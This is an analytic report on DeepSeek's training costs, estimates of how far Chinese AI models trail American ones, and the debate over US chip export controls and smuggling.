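- Final training to make it a usable assistant: 5,000 hours
- Total: 2,788,000 hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5,576,000

DeepSeek ran its own chips, so it did not pay this rent. At $3 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $8.4 million. A market rent includes a share of the chips' purchase price and the electricity, but only for the hours of the run. Anyone repeating the run on their own hardware would have to buy 2,048 chips first. If an H800 cost about the same as an H100, at $20,000 to $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $41 million to $51 million.

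DeepSeek was open about the limits of the sum. The same paragraph of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that gives the total says that it excludes earlier research and test runs. The sum leaves out a good deal:

- experiments on designs, algorithms and data, including the months of work that Patel and colleagues say went into latent attention
- an early model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's final training
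- the staff, about 150 people by the same analysis, some of them allegedly with offers of more than $1.3 million
- the collection and cleaning of the data
- any chips beyond the 2,048 in the run, and any time when those chips were doing something else
- the cost of running the finished model for users
- R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000, based on 147,000 H800 hours at the same $2 rate. Of that, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples, and $82,000 for training R1 itself. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

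Several news reports misread the $294,000 figure. Business Today's *DeepSeek says it trained AI for just US$294,000, shaking up global tech* (2025) attributed it to an 80-hour run on 512 chips, but that run accounts for only $82,000 of it. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the $294,000 with Altman's figure of more than $100 million for OpenAI's training. Since R1 starts from V3, the comparison should use the combined cost of both models, about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported this correctly.

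The $294,000 is DeepSeek's own claim, and outsiders can check it less well than the V3 figure. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, and warned that this was as likely to be too high as too low. It was least sure how many answers the model wrote at each step. It assumed about 65,000, but DeepSeek later reported 512. With only 512, the cost should have been a much smaller fraction of Epoch AI's estimate than the roughly 30% DeepSeek reported. Either the chips worked much less efficiently than Epoch AI assumed, or the true cost was higher than DeepSeek reported. The first explanation is plausible because reinforcement learning leaves chips waiting, for example while other programs test the model's code.

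Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the computing cost out of the January paper because it would have shown that the company had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek's later figures, for 512 chips, do not support this, but a company hiding chips would not have published figures that revealed them.

### Final run, total spending and price

People arguing about DeepSeek's costs often confused three figures. The final-run cost is the price of computing time for the training run that produced a model. A laboratory's total spending also includes research, failed runs, staff and hardware. The price users pay is a commercial decision and can be far above, or even below, the cost of running the model.

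| Figure | Kind of quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Final-run cost | V3's training, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour |
| $294,000 | Final-run cost | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, including R1-Zero |
| About $1.6 billion | Total spending | Patel and colleagues' estimate of what DeepSeek's servers cost to buy |
| $944 million | Total spending | Their estimate of the cost of operating those servers |
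| $2.19 per million output tokens | Price | What DeepSeek charged customers for R1 |

The $1.6 billion depends on an estimate by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek could use around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Patel and colleagues did not show how they counted the chips, so the total is an informed guess.

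Even if the $1.6 billion estimate is right, it does not contradict DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, because the V3 run used about 4% of the chips in that estimate for less than two months. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* nevertheless presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs", comparing one training run with the hardware of a whole company and its parent. Investors had made the same mistake in the opposite direction when they compared that run with the budgets of whole American companies.

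Total spending matters more for judging who can compete at the frontier. A new company with $6 million could not have produced V3, because the design came out of years of experiments on thousands of chips. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American AI laboratories. The SemiAnalysis estimate makes his claim believable.

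Price is the worst guide of the three to what a model cost to make. Epoch AI thought the gap between o1's price and R1's mostly reflected OpenAI's large profit margins, and that DeepSeek was charging little more than its running costs. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was making no money. They added that Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a reasoning model Google had released a month before R1, was considerably cheaper still.

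Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not sell R1 at cost. R1 and V3 have the same architecture, so a token should cost DeepSeek roughly the same to produce with either. Yet DeepSeek's standard price for V3's output was $1.10 per million tokens, half of R1's, and a temporary discount had cut it to about $0.30. Unless DeepSeek was losing money on V3, it was making some on R1.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

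Amodei's essay of January 2025 made the best-known case that V3's cost was unremarkable. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his reasoning. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 matching GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less than training the originals. He judged V3 worse than those models by about a factor of two, meaning it was as good as they could have been with half the compute. Together, the two factors put V3's expected cost about eight times below theirs. He concluded that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

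Amodei also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, a detail Willison had not seen anywhere before. If "a few" means $30 million to $45 million, an eightfold reduction gives $3.8 million to $5.6 million. V3 cost $5.6 million, so on Amodei's assumptions its cost was on or slightly above the trend.

Epoch AI estimates a slower trend, with costs falling about threefold a year. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, so at that rate costs would have fallen by a factor of 2.3 to 3. With his factor of two for quality, a model like V3 should have cost about $5 million to $10 million. V3's cost is at the low end of this range.

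The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of two. Without it, Amodei's own rate gives an expected cost of $7.5 million to $15 million, which makes V3 up to 2.7 times cheaper than expected. Amodei called the factor "quite generous" to DeepSeek, but it is his own judgement about a competitor. In DeepSeek's published comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 by 50.8% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified and by 65.0% to 59.1% on graduate-level science questions, while V3 was far ahead in competition mathematics and programming. V3 was probably somewhat worse at the work most customers pay for, so some discount is fair. But because the starting cost is vague and the discount is a guess, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek was exactly on the trend or up to about twice as efficient.

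Meta released Llama 3 70B eight months before V3. With training efficiency improving threefold a year, DeepSeek should have needed about half the compute to match it. DeepSeek did use about half, and V3 was also a much better model. So V3 was ahead of the trend compared with the best American open-weight developer, but not compared with the best closed ones. Epoch AI reached a similar view and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency.

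The cost of AI falls because researchers keep finding better methods, and some of the methods behind V3 were DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek had introduced latent attention with its V2 model in mid-2024. Patel and colleagues reported that many leading American laboratories noticed the technique, and expected Western companies to almost immediately copy any improvement DeepSeek published.

Amodei said little about R1 in his argument about cost. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests had called "significantly more important than R1". The cost figures suggest why someone might suspect this, since reinforcement learning added about 5% to the cost of V3 and doubled its score on a hard mathematics exam. Patel and colleagues explained that the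 method was new, so small amounts of money still produced large gains. Any company with a good base model could have done the same in early 2025, but few had one as good as V3.

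## How far behind the frontier Chinese models were, and are

DeepSeek released R1 46 days after OpenAI released the full version of o1. Over the next two years, analysts' estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from one week to ten months, largely because they measured different things. Most estimates of how long China takes to match an American capability fall between about three and ten months, which is inconsistent with both the assumption of a lasting lag of a year or more and the claim that China has caught up.

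### Four measures of the gap

People use "the gap" for at least four quantities:

- Release gap: the number of days between the public release of an American model and the release of its Chinese rival.
- Time to match: how long ago an American model first reached the level that a Chinese model has just reached. This is the capability lag in the strict sense.
- Score gap: the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same test on the same date.
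- Compute gap: the difference in the computing power that developers in the two countries own, rent or pay for.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb defines a new model's time to match as the time between its release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one number. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it came out in June 2026, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

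GLM-5.2's score gap depended heavily on the week it was measured. The model came out nine points behind the best American model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 and which Anthropic had released seven days earlier. Without Fable 5, the best American model would have been Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56 according to the LessWrong post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, and the gap would have been five points. Fable 5's release nearly doubled the score gap but did not change the time to match.

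The time gap and the score gap can also move in opposite directions. Suppose American models gain 10 points in one year and 30 the next, while China's time to match falls from six months to four. The score gap would grow from 5 points at the end of the first year to 10 at the end of the second, even though China was catching up in time. The compute gap is even less closely tied to the other two, because a developer with few chips can keep pace for a while by using them better or by copying.

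### R1 and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. DeepSeek's preview, R1-Lite-Preview, had come out 69 days after o1-preview. All three gaps are accurate, so a writer can make China look closer or further behind by choosing among them.

DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched the full o1, which suggests a gap of 46 days, the time between the two releases. But in a footnote to the scenario *AI 2027*, the forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the "true gap is wider than a month" because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. It therefore presumably had an earlier model about as good as R1 a few months before o1's launch. If it had that model three months before, the gap was about four and a half months.

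OpenAI had a stronger version of o1 at least 130 days before DeepSeek released R1. It published that version's scores in September 2024, when it released o1-preview, but held back the model itself. DeepSeek also had an early R1 model before the public release, in time to use its outputs in training V3, which came out in December. Comparing OpenAI's internal date with DeepSeek's public one therefore overstates the gap. A fair comparison needs both internal dates, which neither company has published.

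R1 was much further from the frontier at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps to finish a task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, later ran R1 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs. R1 solved 25.4% of the problems, about half of the 49.2% that DeepSeek had reported. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, R1 scored 16.7%. CAISI did not publish o1's scores alongside these, so R1's lag in days can't be calculated from them, but they show how narrow its strengths were.

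*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) claimed that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but the article's comparison with 2026 is useful. It considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. By this standard, Chinese models were further behind in January 2025, when investors panicked, than in the summer of 2026.

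### Estimates from 2025 and early 2026

When Washington issued its first chip controls in October 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). By 2024 the usual estimate was one to two years. In May 2025, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, put the lag at three to six months and shrinking. This estimate rested mainly on public Elo scores, which rate models by their results in head-to-head comparisons. Recorded Future expected Chinese models to lead at times or in some sectors, but thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States for good by 2030.

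Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that time was American.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and readers often mistake this for a comparison of China with the United States. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag since January 2023 at three months, or about seven points on the index. This is much shorter than the Chinese lag, partly because some of the best open models in those years were American, such as Meta's Llama. By 2026 the leading open models were mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons were nearly the same. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, found an average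 lag of four months and eight points since January. Under a stricter rule for what counts as a match, the lag was six months.

CAISI was less impressed by the Chinese models of 2025. That autumn it found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In December, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 66.7%, which had come out more than five months earlier.

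### Three answers for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 to a calmer reception than R1's. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 was not competitive with the best American models and gave no sign that Chinese companies were closing the gap. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek agreed with much of this. The company conceded in its technical paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". McGuire suspected that the gap was widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research.

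DeepSeek judged V4 to be three to six months behind the frontier, but its benchmark results suggested a smaller gap. According to CAISI (2026), those results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own tests put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI got its eight months from a method that schools use to compare exams. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

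$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties to the test results, then converted the capabilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also new in April, at 1260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

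CAISI has an institutional interest in the result, since part of its job is to assess foreign AI for the American government. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 on its own servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's reported scores. The weighting is more open to argument, because each of five subject areas counted equally and V4's result in abstract reasoning came from a single test, ARC-AGI-2, on which it did badly.

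CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 two months later suggests that such choices matter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so the Chinese lag had apparently fallen by two months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on all but one of the tests reported for both. The exception was a set of hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 about 32%. The new evaluation had no abstract reasoning section, which probably explains part of the apparent two-month gain.

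### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

In July 2026 the gap briefly seemed to close. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. scaling01 gave these counts in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and wrote that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested it had caught up with all three. Chow reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after K3 and a new Alibaba model.

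Government testers contradicted this within days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI gave K3 a simulated corporate network to attack in 32 steps. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The testers also asked models to build working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

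K3 was still a large advance on other open models, and it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the result as consistent with an earlier AISI study, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted as AISI's first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. According to NDTV, that study found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. This is the clearest evidence of a narrowing gap, although hacking is only one skill.

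K3 soon lost its standing. In September, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came sixth on LiveBench, a public test of reasoning and problem-solving. No Chinese model, including K3, had ranked as high there since R1. By November, Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro, which scored 47 on an index where the best American model scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). The index had changed its method, so this 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the smaller ones from earlier in the year.

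The most optimistic figure for China came in October, when Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3% on LiveBench, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed wrote that American restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Ahmed also cited current estimates of three to six months from Firefox maker Mozilla, and six to seven months for GLM-5.3 from Epoch AI.

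| Date | Source | What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese and American models, mainly on public Elo scores | 3 to 6 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since 2023 | 3 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier, in DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 and American models, on public and private tests | 8 months |
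| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Release dates of K3 and three American models | 7 to 49 days |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best scores on LiveBench | 3% |
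| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese and American models, if restrictions bite | Up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Many tests have become too easy to separate good models from the best. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored V4 within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. An analyst who mostly uses mathematics tests will therefore find a much smaller gap than one who uses long software tasks. SPAR Research, a programme that runs AI safety projects, found in March 2026 that the measured gap varied almost fivefold between metrics.

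Bloomberg's 3% has a similar weakness. DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench, 2.3 points or about 3% below the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model. But if a perfect score is 100, DeepSeek fell short by 18.9 points and Anthropic by 16.6, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14% larger. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the small gap at the top also doesn't reflect the larger difference further down.

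Another problem with public tests is that developers can tune their models to them, and the questions may end up in training data by accident. Evaluators guard against both with held-out tests, whose questions they keep private. Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 held up worst on one of these, PortBench. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

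The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared when the first closed and the first open model passed each score on many benchmarks. The gap was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. If this holds for the Chinese models in Epoch AI's comparison, a four-month gap on public tests could mean seven or eight months in practice, which is about what CAISI found for V4.

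The same post also describes an error in the other direction. To keep their questions private, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI hosted the models itself, so poor hosting cannot explain the gap it measured.

Dishonest reporting by Chinese companies is not a good explanation either. SPAR Research compared 194 developer-published scores with independent results for the same models and found that the developers' scores were about five points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. A model can also do better on tests than in practical work even when its developer reports the scores truthfully.

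All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside a company can test. CAISI's estimate for V4 covered only publicly released models, so it excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April without a general release. Mythos Preview later scored 80% on PortBench, nearly twice V4's score. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that companies often release a model a few months after getting internal results, partly because of safety testing. Estimates based on public releases therefore probably understate what American laboratories have, though they are a good measure of what American customers can buy and perhaps of what Chinese companies could learn from.

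### Which kind of "well behind"

The lasting-lag assumption was that the best Chinese models would typically stay a year or more behind the frontier. Measurements of how long they took to match frontier models contradict it. Epoch AI's series shows a lag of 14 months at one point since 2023, but the average is seven months, and none of the later estimates reaches a year. Counting unreleased models could add a few months, which would bring the highest estimates close to a year, but the typical lag would still be shorter.

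The milder claim that China remains behind and has never led holds up well. No Chinese model has ever topped Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek itself put V4 behind the frontier. K3's seven-day release gap did not refute this, because the government tests showed that K3 was still behind.

How far Chinese models trail the frontier depends on the kind of work. They are not well behind in answering hard questions with short answers. On FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science problems, V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 74% to 72%. But in mid-2026 they were well behind in building software attacks or rewriting whole programs without help.

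The claim is strongest for compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. This overstates the national gap because MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the gap is narrower, with the leading American company having twice the compute of a Chinese national project and the other American companies together having five times as much. So far, a tenfold disadvantage in spending has coincided with a lag of months, so a shortage of chips is not enough to show that China must be years behind.

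Even a short lag can matter if progress is fast. scaling01 estimated that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the frontier model can. If the length doubled every eight months instead, the lagging model could handle tasks half as long.

The lag could also grow because Chinese companies release models less often. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and that a source told Reuters new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model into 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not come until mid-2027. If Moonshot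 loses all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

Most estimates of time to match give the lag on the day a model comes out, when it is shortest. A company that is six months behind on release day and releases a model every six months will be a year behind just before its next release. With a year between releases, it would be 18 months behind. China's lag would be shorter if another Chinese company had released something better in the meantime.

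## What R1 does and does not show about export controls

Chinese models have trailed American ones by months for most of the time that export controls have applied. Some commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, and others as proof that Washington needed stricter ones. Both claims about cause depend on how Chinese companies would have fared with unrestricted access to chips.

Let $L_1$ be China's capability lag with the controls and $L_0$ the lag it would have had without them. The effect of the controls on the lag is the difference:

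$$E = L_1 - L_0$$

Epoch AI's average of seven months is an estimate of $L_1$, China's lag with export controls. The effect of the controls is the difference between $L_1$ and $L_0$, the lag China would have had without them. If China would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls added nothing to its lag. If it would have drawn level, they added seven months, and if it would have been three months ahead, they added ten. R1 provides some evidence about $L_1$ but almost none about $L_0$.

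### Why R1 is a weak test

The effect of export controls on Chinese AI is hard to isolate because there is no comparable case without them. American companies are a poor comparison because they differ in more than their access to chips. Brookings attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories to both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the shortage would therefore exist even without the controls.

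The rules also changed while DeepSeek was working. Companies in China could legally buy A100s until October 2022, H800s until October 2023, and H20s after that. The week after R1's release, the policy researchers Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, 15 months before R1. DeepSeek trained the model on chips it could have bought before those restrictions began.

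Press coverage also focused on the one laboratory that succeeded and overlooked Chinese startups that gave up on large models because they could not get chips. DeepSeek was unusual in having High-Flyer's early stock of A100s. If the controls held back most Chinese developers but not the one with a stockpile, anyone judging the controls by DeepSeek would underestimate their effect.

### The argument that the controls failed

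The argument has three premises:

1. Washington meant the controls to stop China from building a model like R1.
2. A Chinese company built one.
3. The shortage of chips pushed the company to find more efficient methods, so the controls helped their target.

Versions of this argument appeared within weeks of R1's release. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described the release as "contrary to what export controls promised". *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, claimed that cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on massive computing resources. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of the think tank RAND thought that limits on chips had pushed firms like DeepSeek to optimise, which made their models cheaper to train and run.

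Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were never designed to keep China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. But officials had expected the 2022 rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, and nobody could have trained V3 in two months on 2,048 V100s. Officials wanted to prevent roughly what happened, so Amodei's account of their aims is too convenient.

DeepSeek built R1 with chips that the first version of the US export controls allowed Nvidia to sell. R1 is therefore good evidence that Washington set the thresholds badly in 2022, but it doesn't show what happens when a country really can't buy good chips.

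The third premise is partly right. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom instructions to work around the H800's slow links, and would have had much less reason to do so with H100s. But latent attention and the mixture-of-experts design save memory and computation on any chip. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's longer paper on DeepSeek and Huawei, points out that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency and had a huge financial incentive to do so. High-Flyer was already obsessed with fast computing before the controls existed.

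Even if scarcity produced some of DeepSeek's methods, the controls helped China only if those methods were worth more than the chips it lost access to. Heim and Huang doubted that efficiency comes from having few chips. DeepSeek developed its techniques by trial and error on a large cluster, so a lab may need many chips to learn how to use fewer.

### What defenders of the controls reply

The simplest reply is that DeepSeek did not need to break the rules. Allen cites reporting by the technology news site The Information that the A800 and H800 were close enough to the original chips that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell them. Allen agrees that this was a policy failure and thinks DeepSeek's success largely reflects the delayed effect of the flawed 2022 rules.

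The second reply is that export controls take time to have an effect, because a data centre keeps working for years after its owner loses the right to buy more chips. In January 2025, Heim and Huang wrote that Chinese companies were still using centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. They expected the real test to come when the Chinese centres needed upgrading. This argument is reasonable, but defenders of the controls can use it to excuse any result if they never say when the effects should appear. It is also becoming less convincing, because more than three years have now passed since October 2023.

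Defenders also argue that efficiency gains don't favour the side with fewer chips. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets smaller developers reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", which lets larger ones build something better. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any given result. A company with 10,000 chips can now do what used to take 20,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000, so the larger company still has ten times as much effective compute. That lead matters less if the concern is a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help with cyberattacks, because the smaller company will reach that level sooner than it would have without the new method. Heim and Huang accept this and want governments to prepare for capabilities to spread.

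Allen adds that since 2022 Nvidia has been able to sell every chip its manufacturer could make, so chips that did not go to China went to other customers, mostly American ones. Lifting the controls would have given China more compute and American companies less.

Defenders of export controls expect chip shortages to show first in serving users. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute to run models for customers. A country with limited chips can still set aside enough for one training run, but it will struggle to run the resulting model for hundreds of millions of people. DeepSeek had widespread outages after R1's release and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, while Allen thinks it ran short of computing capacity.

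Later usage figures are harder to interpret. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, reported over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and between 10 million and 150 million monthly users for each leading Chinese model. They attribute the gap to limited trust and funding as well as limited compute. Yet Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Because most of these models have open weights, companies outside China can run them on chips that China cannot buy. Open release therefore lets Chinese developers avoid part of the constraint that Heim and Huang expected to appear first.

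### Heim, Allen and Amodei compared

These three are the best-known defenders of the controls, and they disagree about what the controls can achieve. Heim expects the least effect on individual models. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year. That was too strong, since government testers still found Chinese models well behind at the end of 2025. He thought parity would not matter much because the American advantage lay in total compute, which determines how many AI "workers" a country can run. The article's chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one, though the text puts the ratio at roughly ten to one.

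Allen believes it is "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead without the controls, which means $L_0$ may be negative. His evidence is that before the controls Chinese companies were producing more AI patents than American ones and spending nearly as much on data centres. This is suggestive, but China also led in paper counts while its language models were poor. He considers a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, and he thinks success depends on stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

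Amodei cares most about the next stage of AI development. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get those chips, both countries would have such systems, but if it couldn't, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He also argued that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, so its success was no surprise. If he is right, R1 doesn't show that the controls failed, but they also had not yet limited DeepSeek much. Amodei nevertheless took the company's mixed collection of chips as a sign that the controls were "actually working".

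By 2026 Anthropic was less cautious, calling the controls "incredibly successful" and saying that Chinese laboratories had come close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its claim is hard to refute because it can credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes when they catch up.

### DeepSeek's chips and the smuggling question

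Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek could use around 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, but others misreported the estimate in early 2025. Amodei at first described the chips in interviews as 50,000 H100s and later corrected himself, while Heim and Huang wrote of 50,000 H800s. The H800s and H20s in the estimate could all have been bought legally. Nvidia has never been allowed to sell the H100 in China, so any H100s in a Chinese data centre were almost certainly smuggled.

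V3's design supports DeepSeek's claim to have trained it on H800s, because engineers using H100s would hardly have gone to such lengths to reduce traffic between chips. But this doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company, and some Chinese media claimed that DeepSeek used them for R1. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. As of April 2026, DeepSeek had not said whether its Nvidia chips were subject to export bans, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

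Smuggling certainly happens. In mid-2024, The Information interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. At $20,000 to $25,000 a chip, the eight would have sold at least 32,000 to 40,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if buyers paid a premium. Before inspections, smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, described a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" that reportedly bought $390 million of Dell and Supermicro servers and sent them to China through Malaysia. The American agency that enforces the export controls had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025 to police hundreds of technologies, including chips.

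In the largest known evasion of the export controls, Huawei used shell companies to order processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Government officials told Allen that TSMC made more than 2 million of them, and Heim estimates about 3 million. Two dies make one Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time. Allen's sources said that about 75% of these chips survived assembly and that each ran finished models about 60% as fast as an H100. At those rates, 2 million dies would be equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. Heim's estimate is about a million H100s.

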